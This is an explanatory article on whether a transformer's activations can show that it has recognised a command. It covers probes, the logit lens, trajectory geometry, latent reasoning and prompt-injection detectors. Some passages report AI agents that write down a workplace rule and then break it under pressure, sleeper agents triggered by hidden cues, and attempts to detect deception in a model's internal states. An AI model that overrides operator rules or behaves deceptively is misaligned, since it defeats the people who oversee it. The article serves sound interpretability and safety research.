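# Can a transformer's internal states show that it has recognised a command?

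## What it means for a transformer to recognise a command

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in most current language models, including those in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, a language model computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Between the input text and the output scores, the model holds only numbers, thousands for every word. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers stand for.

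Suppose a user tells a model to "write this script without macros" (a macro is a named shorthand that expands into a longer piece of code) and gets back a script with no macros. Most people would say that the model recognised the command. That could mean several things about the model's internal states, some easy to establish and some very hard. The difference matters most when the model breaks a rule, because a model that never registered the rule needs a different fix from one that registered it and overrode it.

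### From text to vectors

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table to get the token's embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each token and updates throughout the computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the residual stream to a shared memory, because each layer of the network takes its input from the stream and adds its result without overwriting what was there.

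A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: it compares a token's vector with those of the tokens before it, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted blend of what it finds there. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately. If $h_\ell$ stands for the stream after layer $\ell$, the update rule, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give it, is

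$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Applying the rule layer after layer turns the stream into a plain sum, the embedding plus everything that any layer has added so far:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big).$$

Real models also rescale the vectors along the way, but interpretability papers usually leave this out of the equations to keep the sum easy to see. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for each possible next token.

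Suppose a token's vector in the residual stream has only three numbers, (1, 0, 2). In one layer, attention adds (0, 3, −1) and the MLP adds (1, 0, 0), so the vector leaves the layer as (2, 3, 1). Anyone who kept the three terms can tell that the 3 came from attention.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this restriction in its attention formula as a mask that blocks every later token. In "write this script without macros", the vector at "script" therefore can't hold any information about "without", and the vector at "macros" is the first that can hold the whole instruction.

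### Directions, trajectories and AUROC

The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. To test whether an activation $h$ contains a concept, researchers often look for a direction, which is a fixed vector $\phi$ of the same length as $h$. The projection $\phi^\top h$ is computed by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results, and it should be large when the concept is present and small when it is absent. In the toy stream, the projection onto the direction (0, 1, 0) is 0 before the layer and 3 after it. Barez and colleagues judge the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions to be a useful approximation in some settings, with good support for many concepts and a growing list of counterexamples.

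A "latent trajectory" is a sequence of a model's activation vectors, and the phrase covers two kinds of sequence. The first follows a single token's vector up through the layers. *Before the Choice* (2026) does this for Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and captures 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers each at the last token of the prompt. The second follows the vectors at a single layer from token to token. This method is older than the transformer. Barez and colleagues trace it to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 plotted the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word.

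A direction gives each text a score. AUROC is the usual measure of how well these scores separate positive cases from negative ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1.0, and a value under 0.5 means the detector tends to score negatives above positives. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when positives are rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), only 17% of the cases from one model were positive, so a detector that always answered "no" would have been right 83% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.5.

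### Presence, recognition, use and compliance

The macro instruction, which has a real case behind it, can succeed or fail at four points.

*Presence* means that the activations contain information about the instruction. This is almost automatic for the bare word "macros", because its embedding is added to the stream at that token and stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Finding "macros" in the stream therefore shows little more than that the prompt contained the word. Finding that the model represents macros as *forbidden* is a stronger result, since it must have combined "macros" with "without". *measuring activation control in llms*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point using the word "bread". An activation for "bread" may encode what bread is, or that bread matters to the current instruction, and "Don't think about bread" plausibly requires something like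 a separate AVOID(bread) state.

To recognise a command, a model must represent the text as an instruction that applies to it, and not merely as text it has read. This definition doesn't require awareness or experience. Suppose a user asks for a French translation of an email that contains the sentence "write this script without macros". The model has no script to write, so the ban on macros doesn't apply to it. Whether a command applies also depends on its source. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes instruction following as a process in which the model identifies the instructions in its context, works out which are active, and then produces a response that satisfies those. An instruction is active unless it conflicts with one from a more privileged source. If the company that runs the assistant has required macros in every script, a model that represents a user's ban on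 macros as binding has misjudged the ban's status, even if it has stored the words accurately.

*Use* means that this representation causally affects what the model computes next. A ban on macros could be readable from the activations even though the model writes the code without using it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fits a classifier to the hidden states at every layer, and notes that whether the model uses a direction found this way "is a separate question". In *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, a post on LessWrong, a classifier could tell from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B whether a question was answerable, with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, yet the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. The information may still have had an effect that was too weak to change the answers, or have influenced some other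 computation, but the classifier's score could not have been used to predict the model's behaviour.

*Compliance* means that the output does what the instruction asks. An observer can judge it without examining the model's internal states, and a model can produce a script that looks free of macros despite a failure at any of the four points.

| Point of failure | What happened | Why the script can still look right |
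|---|---|---|
| Presence | The software shortened a long conversation and dropped the sentence | The task never called for a macro |
| Recognition | The model represents the sentence as part of a quoted email | The model seldom writes macros anyway |
| Use | The model represents the ban, but the computation that produces the code does not depend on it | Habit again leads to plain code |
| Compliance | The ban affects the code without fully governing it | The script defines no macro but loads a file that does |

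A script full of macros is just as ambiguous, since a failure at any of the same points could have produced it.

### Why the output does not settle the matter

Barez and colleagues point out that two models that behave identically on every test may be running quite different computations. Researchers have documented two forms of this problem with instructions, in which a model either complies with an instruction without recognising it or recognises it without complying.

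A model can easily comply with a command by accident. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to leave five ingredients out of its recipes, then tried to predict from its hidden states which ingredients it would omit. An ingredient can be missing because the training suppressed it or because the dish never needed it. A Scandinavian salmon recipe, for example, would contain no soy sauce even without the training. Agarwal could not tell these cases apart and proposed repeating the experiment with something like a ban on an outdated library call in code, where one can tell from the task whether the ban applies. A ban on macros is close to the kind of constraint Agarwal proposed.

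*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) tracked 4,123 instructions that software projects had written for their coding agents, and only 2,053 of them, just under half, ever applied to a code change. A lack of violations among the rest would not show that the agents followed them, because the agents had no occasion to break them.

*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested robot-control models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Five of the six model versions completed the designated task in 92 to 96% of trials with the proper instruction and in 2.5 to 9% with no instruction, so the instruction did select the task. But when the instruction was empty, neutral or nonsense, five of the versions still completed *some* task in 30.5 to 94% of trials. Seeing the arm start to move after a command would therefore not have shown that the command made it start.

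*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can recognise a command without obeying it. The researchers gave 12 open models office tasks in which the agent could not reach the goal without breaking a workplace rule. In one condition, the software kept urging the agent to finish. Under that pressure, agents broke the rule in 43.6% of runs when it appeared in an internal document, compared with 8.5% when the user stated the same rule in the request. Failure to notice the rule does not explain the violations, because in 98.3% of the document cases the rule was in the agent's context before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 cases judged by another language model, the agent had also written the rule down in its reasoning before acting.

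Those two figures are not equally strong evidence of recognition. The rule's appearance shows only that the text entered the model's input. When an agent restates a rule and then gives a reason for overriding it (most often the user's goal), it would be odd to deny that the agent recognised the rule in some sense. The transcript cannot show whether the stated reason actually caused the violation.

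Most outputs reveal less about what a model has recognised. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) gave models two conflicting instructions of equal authority. The models acknowledged the conflict in 72% of responses when asked directly whether both instructions could be satisfied, but mentioned it in only 22% during ordinary tasks. The paper concludes that simple inability to recognise the conflict cannot explain this silence. That seems right about what the models can recognise when asked, but the question is itself a new prompt, and it may have led a model to work out a conflict that it had not represented during the task.

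Refusals have the same ambiguity. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a safety audit of models that take images as well as text, scores each response separately for whether it shows awareness of the specific hazard and whether it withholds help. This identifies "blind" refusals, which show no sign that the model understood why it should refuse. A single safe-or-unsafe score counts these as successes. Even with two scores, awareness is judged by what the response mentions, so a model that recognised the hazard but refused without comment would be classed as refusing blindly.

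*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses a better behavioural test. It gives a model the same input under two different instructions, so that a difference between the answers reflects the instruction. A similar test for macros would take a task for which the model normally writes a macro and run it several times with the sentence and several times without. If the macros disappear only when the sentence is present, accident is no longer a good explanation, and the sentence had an effect. But it might have the same effect inside a quoted email, in which case the model would be reacting to the words without recognising a command.

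### What verification would require

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the aim of interpretability as explaining what an internal state means "in a way that can be verified". A readout is any method that turns activations into a statement about what the model represents, such as a small classifier (a probe) or a second language model that describes the activations in words. To verify that the model recognised the macro instruction, a readout must be right about this model on this run, someone must be able to state why it is right, and it must pass a test that it could have failed.

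A detector that does well on average can still be wrong about a single case. One with an AUROC of 0.93 ranks about 7 in 100 pairs of positive and negative cases wrongly, and an investigator can't tell from that score whether the detector is wrong about the case in dispute. The score may also not hold on new material. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared ten probes for predicting when a model would emit a particular marker. One probe reached 0.931 on one benchmark but fell below 0.5 on another, and its median over four benchmarks was 0.485. An investigator therefore needs ground truth, an independent record of the right answer, for cases that closely resemble the one in dispute.

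Requiring a stated reason guards against readouts that are correct only because they track something else. Agarwal's best probe predicted the missing ingredients with 83.8% accuracy, but it may have done so by detecting the cuisine. When Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would use, its answer was right 87.8% of the time, so probing a model's internal states is not always more accurate than asking it. For the macro case, somebody would have to explain why a given pattern represents "this command applies to me" rather than "this text mentions macros" or "this looks like a coding task".

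Agarwal's results also illustrate a test that cannot come out otherwise. The probes at layer 8 scored 77.4%, exactly the score obtained by always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient without looking at the hidden states. A readout for the macro instruction should be negative when the sentence is missing from the prompt, when it appears in an email to be translated, and when a higher-ranking instruction cancels it, even though most of the words are the same in the last two cases.

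Researchers disagree about how close current methods come to this standard. Some think the instruction can be read from the activations, either with a classifier or by translating them into plain words. Others think that only an intervention, in which researchers change an activation during the run and track the effect on the output, can show that the model is using the instruction. More sceptical researchers think neither method can yet verify recognition.

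## How an instruction travels through the layers, and why the path is hard to read

The vector at "macros" can already represent the whole instruction "write this script without macros", but the answer begins at a later token. Chat software puts markers around a user's message, and the last marker opens the assistant's turn. The model computes the first word of its answer from the vector at that marker. The marker's embedding is the same in every conversation, so the instruction can affect the first word only if attention carries information about it to the marker's position.

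### From the instruction to the start of the answer

A layer's attention step multiplies each token's activation by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the receiving token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and uses the results to weight the values. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, writes the operation as

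$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ collect the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the marker's query scores 2 against the key at "macros" and 0 against the keys of two other tokens. The weight on "macros" is $e^2/(e^2+1+1)$, about 0.79, and each of the others gets about 0.11. Most of what attention adds at the marker then comes from "macros".

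If a lower layer has already moved information from "without" into the vector at "macros", the value that reaches the marker can include the prohibition. Otherwise the marker may receive only the topic. Studies that intervene on activations look for a compact form of the first case, an instruction vector at the instruction's last token. A layer also runs many attention operations in parallel, each with its own matrices, so information from "without" and "macros" could reach the marker separately and combine there.

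Models do pass facts along in stages like this. To answer "What is the capital of the country where Pelé was born?", a model has to identify Brazil, which the prompt never mentions. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) finds that on two-step questions like this one, an ordinary pretrained model works out the unnamed link at the tokens of the name it starts from (here, "Pelé"), before the last token completes the second step. Earlier work that the paper reviews found the first step fairly reliable and the full chain less so. A command might travel in the same way, with the ban forming at "macros" and later layers retrieving it, but the finding is about facts.

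It would help to know how much each token contributed to the answer. Golden found a way to write the model's final vector $y^*$ as a sum with one term for each input token:

$$y^* = \sum_{i=0}^{k} J_i^{+}(x^*)\, x_i^*.$$

Here $x_i^*$ is the embedding of token $i$, $x^*$ is the whole prompt, and $J_i^{+}$ is a form of Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output number responds to each input number. To make the sum exact, Golden froze the attention weights and other nonlinear parts at their values from that run. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum matched the real output with a relative error of about one in a million.

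The sum still doesn't isolate the instruction. Every matrix depends on the entire prompt, so the term for "macros" also reflects "without", and a different prompt needs a new set of matrices. Freezing the attention weights also hides one way a word can have an effect. If "without" works by making later tokens attend more strongly to "macros", its effect is counted in the term for "macros".

### Why one activation is hard to read

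Models seem to represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) credit Nelson Elhage and colleagues with showing in 2022 that a network can do this by giving concepts directions that are not at right angles to one another. This arrangement is called superposition.

A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Let "macros" have the direction (1, 0), "forbidden" the direction (0, 1) and "code comments" the direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (0.6, 0.8) gives a projection of 0.6 on "macros", 0.8 on "forbidden" and 1 on "code comments". It could come from a prompt about code comments with no prohibition, or from one in which macros and a prohibition are both fairly prominent. A model can still work despite such overlaps if the concepts seldom occur together, and a vector with thousands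 of dimensions has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. But a researcher who measures the projection on "forbidden" will pick up some signal from unrelated concepts.

The instruction may also be spread across several tokens and layers. The ban could be represented at "macros" in the middle layers and at the answer marker in later layers, with parts of it at the tokens in between. Failing to detect it at one token and one layer is therefore weak evidence that it is absent from the model as a whole.

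Reading every layer at once only partly solves the problem, because the coding changes with depth. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) summarises earlier findings that early layers group tokens by surface form, middle layers depend least on exact wording, and late layers mostly encode the next word. The residual stream's magnitude also grows as layers add to it, so a projection of 3 can be large at one layer and small at another.

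The paper's experiments illustrate how much the choice of layers matters. The researchers trained a detector to pick the correct answer to a question using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over eight reasoning benchmarks, it was right 75.6% of the time when it read six layers from the middle third of the network, 63.7% with early layers, 69.5% with late layers and 74.0% with all 32. For detecting factual errors, though, reading all 32 layers worked best. Neither result necessarily applies to detecting commands.

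### The logit lens and the tuned lens

An early attempt to read the intermediate layers came from a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist and who described the logit lens on LessWrong in 2020. It treats an intermediate activation as though it were the last one. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) sets out the construction: take the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, apply the model's final normalisation, and multiply by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model uses to score the possible next tokens:

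$$\tilde{p}_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell) + b_U\big).$$

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the previous section's toy stream, one layer changed a token's vector from (1, 0, 2) to (2, 3, 1). Suppose the first number is the score for "define", a word that opens a macro in the C language, and the second is the score for "print". Leaving out the normalisation, "define" scores higher through the lens before the layer, by 1 to 0, and "print" scores higher after it, by 3 to 2. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* that in ordinary transformers the logit lens tends to show a rough guess in the early layers, which later layers gradually refine.

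The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the last layer's encoding. Nora Belrose and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2023 with the tuned lens, which learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $c_\ell$ for each layer and decodes $A_\ell h_\ell + c_\ell$ instead of $h_\ell$. Training adjusts the matrix and offset to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

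Both lenses predict the next word, which limits what they can reveal about a command. At the token "macros", the most likely next token may be a full stop, whether or not the model has represented the ban. At the answer marker, a ban should lower the rank of macro keywords, but researchers usually look at the top-ranked words. The keywords would also rank low if the task had never called for a macro.

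Another weakness of the tuned lens is that it is trained to match the model's final output, so its training does not reward preserving information that the model holds but does not express. An investigator who suspects that a model registered a ban and then overrode it is looking for that kind of information.

### The shape of the path

A different approach gives up on decoding the vectors and measures the path they take through the layers. Pandey and colleagues usually average the activations over all of a prompt's tokens, which leaves one vector $h^{(\ell)}$ per layer, from the embedding at $\ell = 0$ to the last layer $L$. The length of the path is the total distance covered:

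$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\big\|h^{(\ell+1)} - h^{(\ell)}\big\|.$$

Curvature is the angle between one step and the next. With $v^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)} - h^{(\ell-1)}$ for the step into layer $\ell$,

$$\kappa^{(\ell)} = \arccos\!\left(\frac{v^{(\ell)}\cdot v^{(\ell+1)}}{\|v^{(\ell)}\|\,\|v^{(\ell+1)}\|}\right),$$

which is 0 for a straight line and $\pi/2$, about 1.57 radians, for a right-angled turn. The convergence index compares prompts with one another. For a category such as animals, it is

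$$CI(\ell) = D_{\text{between}}(\ell) - D_{\text{within}}(\ell),$$

the average distance at layer $\ell$ from the category's prompts to all others, minus the average distance among the category's own prompts. A positive value means that the category has drawn together.

Pandey and colleagues ran 150 short prompts through three small models: GPT-2 Small (12 layers), TinyLlama-1.1B (22 layers) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers). The prompts covered semantic categories, rewordings, analogies, multi-step reasoning and ambiguous words, with 30 prompts for each.

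| Measurement | GPT-2 Small | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest convergence index, true categories | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Highest convergence index, shuffled categories | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mean curvature in radians, multi-step reasoning | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Mean curvature in radians, rewordings | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

In GPT-2, the path turned by about 45 degrees per layer on reasoning prompts and about 18 degrees on rewordings. In copies of the networks with random weights, the difference in curvature between families shrank to less than 0.05 radians. When the researchers shuffled the layers, the steady rise in convergence disappeared.

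Those controls are good evidence that the patterns come from training. They are weaker evidence for the paper's suggestion that curvature tracks how demanding a task is, because the reasoning prompts differ from the rewordings in subject and phrasing as well as difficulty. A trained network could be responding to any of these differences. Pandey and colleagues say that their results are observational and don't establish that the geometry affects the output.

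The paper's result on ambiguous words looks the most relevant to commands, but it is the least reliable. In GPT-2, the distance between the vectors for "bank" in a sentence about a river and "bank" in one about savings grew from 0.11 at the embedding to 0.67 at the last layer. The paper calls this a 5.6-fold increase, although the two figures give 6.1, and the plot's caption mentions a 6.5-fold ratio "in mock data". The result deserves little weight until someone repeats it. The same method could compare "macros" after "with" and after "without" to find the layer at which the two vectors separate. A separation would show that the contexts affected the vector differently, but not that either vector represents a prohibition.

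Two paths can have the same length and curvature but pass through different states. For example, suppose one path runs from (1, 0) to (3, 1) through (1, 1), and another runs between the same endpoints through (3, 0). Each has one step of length 1 and one of length 2, with a 90-degree turn between them, so both have length 3. If the first coordinate represents how strongly the model represents the ban, its value at the middle layer is 1 on the first path and 3 on the second. Someone who knew only the length and curvature could not tell whether the model had barely registered the ban by then or had registered it strongly.

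Using more dimensions or adding the convergence index would not reveal a state's content. All three measures depend only on distances and angles, and rotating the whole space changes every coordinate without changing either. To identify the content, a researcher also has to know what at least some of the directions represent.

### What the motion leaves out

Researchers can keep more of the path by recording the change from each layer to the next as a vector. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) does this to judge whether an answer is correct. It computes the displacement $d_{t,\ell} = h_{t,\ell+1} - h_{t,\ell}$ at each token $t$ and layer $\ell$, then trains a small recurrent network on the whole series. The subtraction removes whatever stays the same between layers, which should include much of the prompt's wording, so the network has fewer superficial cues to learn.

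Using displacements instead of raw activations doesn't always help. When the researchers trained on one set of science questions, the raw activations did slightly better on average. When they trained on another, whose prompts usually include a paragraph of background facts, the raw activations transferred much worse to other benchmarks.

Displacements distinguish the two paths in the example, since one goes up and then right and the other goes right and then up. But a third path, from (6, 0) through (6, 1) to (8, 1), has the same displacements as the first, even though its reading for the ban is much higher throughout. This is a serious limitation for commands, because a standing instruction is likely to persist. If the ban enters the stream at layer 10 and stays at the same strength, every later displacement is zero along the ban's direction.

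*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* shows this loss in practice. It compared the displacement method with a linear probe on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions on which random guessing gets about 25%. The probe used a single activation from the middle of Llama 3.1 8B and picked the right answer for 68.6% of the questions. The displacement method could use every token and layer, but its accuracy was 62.2%. The single activation therefore contained information about correctness that the displacement method did not recover, which means that the changes between layers do not fully determine the computation.

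The same paper then restored some of the location information that the displacement method lacked. It added a record of which of 128 learned regions the answer's last activation fell into, and the direction, without the magnitude, of the activations at six layers. The combined detector, trained on ARC-Challenge and tested on seven other reasoning benchmarks, averaged 75.2%, compared with 63.2% for displacements alone and 64.1% for the probe. Making the displacement network four times as wide did not close the gap, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain it. The advantage also held on two larger Qwen models.

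The researchers withheld the rest of the activation from their detector because it reveals the answer's wording, which a detector can exploit without measuring correctness. The detector also works by ranking several candidate answers to the same question, so it can't help an investigator who has only one transcript and one disputed command.

Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference II*, tried to use path geometry on a harder problem. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as a particular year, and then misbehaves. Researchers at Anthropic had built such models on purpose and detected the hidden behaviour with linear probes, but they warned that the signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted it. Manson's idea was that deception without an inserted trigger would still leave a mark on the path's shape. The measure was a "semantic surface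 area",

$$A' = \sum_i \big(S_i + \gamma\,\kappa_i\big),$$

where $S_i$ is the length of step $i$, $\kappa_i$ is a measure of how sharply the path bends there and $\gamma$ sets how much the bending counts. Distances count movement only to the extent that it would change the scores for the next token.

Manson tested two small ordinary models, Gemma3-1b and LLaMA3.2-3b, rather than a sleeper agent. The prompts were conversations in which the assistant had reasoned honestly, deceptively or in one of three other ways, followed by a question about whether an earlier recommendation should be disclosed. Three other language models rated the transparency of each reply as low, medium or high. On the deceptive prompts, LLaMA's mean surface area was 1,276 for low-transparency replies, 2,971 for medium and 2,396 for high. The differences were statistically significant, but the medium group had only five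 replies and the high group had two.

For Gemma, the judges labelled all 61 replies to the deceptive prompts as evasive and low in transparency, so there was nothing to compare. They gave the same labels to 60 of the 63 replies to the honest prompts, so the comparison there rests on the other three. Manson presents this result as cleaner labels revealing a hidden signal, because the p-value fell from 0.555 to 0.048 once replies on which the judges disagreed were removed. Across the two models, explanatory replies tended to have a larger surface area than evasive ones, but this finding is about styles of reply. Whether path geometry can expose a sleeper agent is still open.

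### Models that reason without writing

Reasoning models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The previous section's best evidence of recognition came from these steps, in which agents under pressure wrote down a workplace rule and then broke it. Some newer models carry out the steps as vectors without turning them into words, so that kind of evidence would not exist for them.

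Coconut, a training method from 2024, does this by feeding the model's last activation back in as the next input. An ordinary model instead uses that activation to pick a token, then feeds in the token's embedding. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, the model starts training with written steps, and each stage replaces one of them with a vector until no text is left. A related method, CODI, trains the model alongside one that writes its steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that CODI pulls the silent model's hidden states towards those of the writing model at particular points. Neither method is fully stable. According to *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), the vectors can collapse into near-copies of one another as the number of silent steps grows.

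Before decoding the silent steps, Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked whether the models needed them. They trained GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B with both methods, allowed six silent steps, and then cut the steps short. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no silent steps, whereas models with written reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their steps. The puzzle answers barely depended on the silent steps, so decoding them would have explained little about those answers. The silent steps did matter on arithmetic word problems, so the researchers decoded those steps.

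In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the silent steps of a Coconut model, 30, 40 and 70 each ranked as the most likely token at successive points. Over the whole test set, they counted a solution as found if its numbers appeared in the right order among the ten most likely tokens at each step. Inputs to a calculation could also come from the question. They found a valid solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems and in 24% to 36% of wrongly answered ones. Solutions borrowed from other problems turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, even with five chances each, so the length of the lists alone does not explain the matches.

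Without the allowance for numbers from the question, however, the rate for three of the four models fell to between 8% and 17%. Those models stored the results of their calculations but mostly did not store the inputs.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tested the decoding by changing a number in the question and checking whether the decoded result changed to match. For the GPT-2 Coconut model, they could assemble a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The Llama version did up to 49 percentage points worse. The researchers still call their evidence correlational, because a decoded number can change with the question without the model using it to reach the answer.

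Models that repeat their layers have been harder to decode. Huginn-3.5B, a recurrent-depth model, has two opening blocks, four middle blocks that it can repeat any number of times, and two closing blocks. With 16 passes through the middle blocks, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks before the model produces output. Lu and colleagues gave it sums such as (9 + 8) × 2 and told it to answer directly. If it worked step by step, the intermediate result should rise up the decoded list before the final answer. In the 67 suitable problems that Huginn got right, the two rose together, and the final answer was ahead from early on. The order briefly reversed at around the sixth pass in most examples, but the researchers do not explain why.

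The results also depended on which lens they used. Besides the logit lens, they used a "coda lens", which runs an activation through Huginn's two closing blocks before decoding it. From the same activation after the fourth middle block, the logit lens produced "inc", "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced "6", "5" and "1". After the first middle block, the logit lens produced digits and the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification". Someone who used only one lens on one block could have concluded either that the model was doing arithmetic or that it wasn't, depending on which lens and block they chose.

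This may be related to the shape of the loop. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) reports a finding by Blayney and colleagues that each layer in a looped model settles at its own fixed point, so the activations end up repeating the same cycle. The path keeps getting longer even when nothing changes from one pass to the next, which is another reason not to equate a long path with a lot of reasoning. Many looped models may also do little after the first passes. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) followed eight of them and found that the next-token prediction settled early in most, but gradually in Huginn.

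Failing to decode a model's intermediate steps doesn't show that there were none. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studied looped transformers on tasks whose correct intermediate values are known. Successful models ended up assigning a high probability to the right answer, but the logit lens assigned little probability to many of the intermediate values, especially on the early passes. The models may have represented those values in a form the lens can't read, or they may have reached the answer in a different way.

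A trained readout may recover more. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), which included models of up to 8 billion parameters, reports that a simple linear map could rebuild written reasoning steps from latent vectors with high fidelity. The conflict with the Huginn results is probably smaller than it looks. Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, so their vectors can be expected to resemble the written steps, whereas Huginn's latent reasoning had no such supervision. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspect that their encouraging results may be an artefact of that training, and that the logit lens may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

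Even in the favourable cases, the decoded lists contained mostly numbers and rarely the operators (plus or times) that specify what to do with them. For the macro instruction, a readout with the same gap would omit "without" and therefore miss the ban. An investigator could borrow the editing test and change "without" to "with", but would first have to decide which entry in the decoded list should change.

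## The case for detecting instructions with probes

The logit lens turns an activation into a list of likely next words, while a probe tests for one thing the researcher chose in advance, such as whether the model has just read an instruction. A probe can't reveal anything else, but researchers can check its results against ground truth more easily than they can check a list of decoded words.

Most of the evidence comes from work on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in a web page, email or file that a model reads while doing something else for its user. Prompt injection suits probing because the researchers insert the instructions themselves, so they know which texts contain one.

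### How a linear probe works

A linear probe projects an activation $h$ onto a direction $w$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training sets the probe's weights $w$ and the constant. In the toy stream, one layer turned (1, 0, 2) into (2, 3, 1). With weights of (0, 1, 0) and a constant of −1.5, the total is −1.5 before that layer and 1.5 after it, so the probability rises from 0.18 to 0.82.

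To find the weights, researchers collect activations from texts with and without an instruction, label them $y = 1$ or $y = 0$, and minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big],$$

which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The language model itself doesn't change. The researchers then score the probe on texts that it has not seen. This step is essential because an activation often has more numbers than there are training examples. With 4,096 weights and 200 examples, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if someone assigned them by tossing a coin.

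A linear probe is appealing because it can do very little computation of its own. If it succeeds on new texts, the activation probably already contained the information in a simple form.

### Before and after the outside text

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, presented TaskTracker, which takes two readings from the model. The first comes after the model has processed only the user's request, and the second after it has also processed the outside text. In both cases, a template asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and TaskTracker reads the activation at the input's last token. It then subtracts one reading from the other:

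$$\Delta_\ell = h_\ell(\text{request and text}) - h_\ell(\text{request}).$$

The subtraction removes much of what the request contributes, and a linear probe classifies the remainder as clean or poisoned.

The researchers built more than 500,000 examples by pairing questions with paragraphs, mostly from Wikipedia, and inserting a second task into some of the paragraphs. The tasks inserted for training were trivia questions, routine language tasks and everyday instructions. The researchers deliberately left malicious requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) out of the training data, then tested the probe on both and on a separate set of coding tasks. They also included some longer test documents to check that the probe was not just detecting the extra length of texts with an inserted task.

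The probes reached an AUROC above 0.99 on six models. An earlier version of the paper, *Are you still on track!?*, gives the scores layer by layer for four of them. At the earliest layer tested, the AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.83. By layer 7 it was at least 0.955 for every model, and each model's best layer reached at least 0.994.

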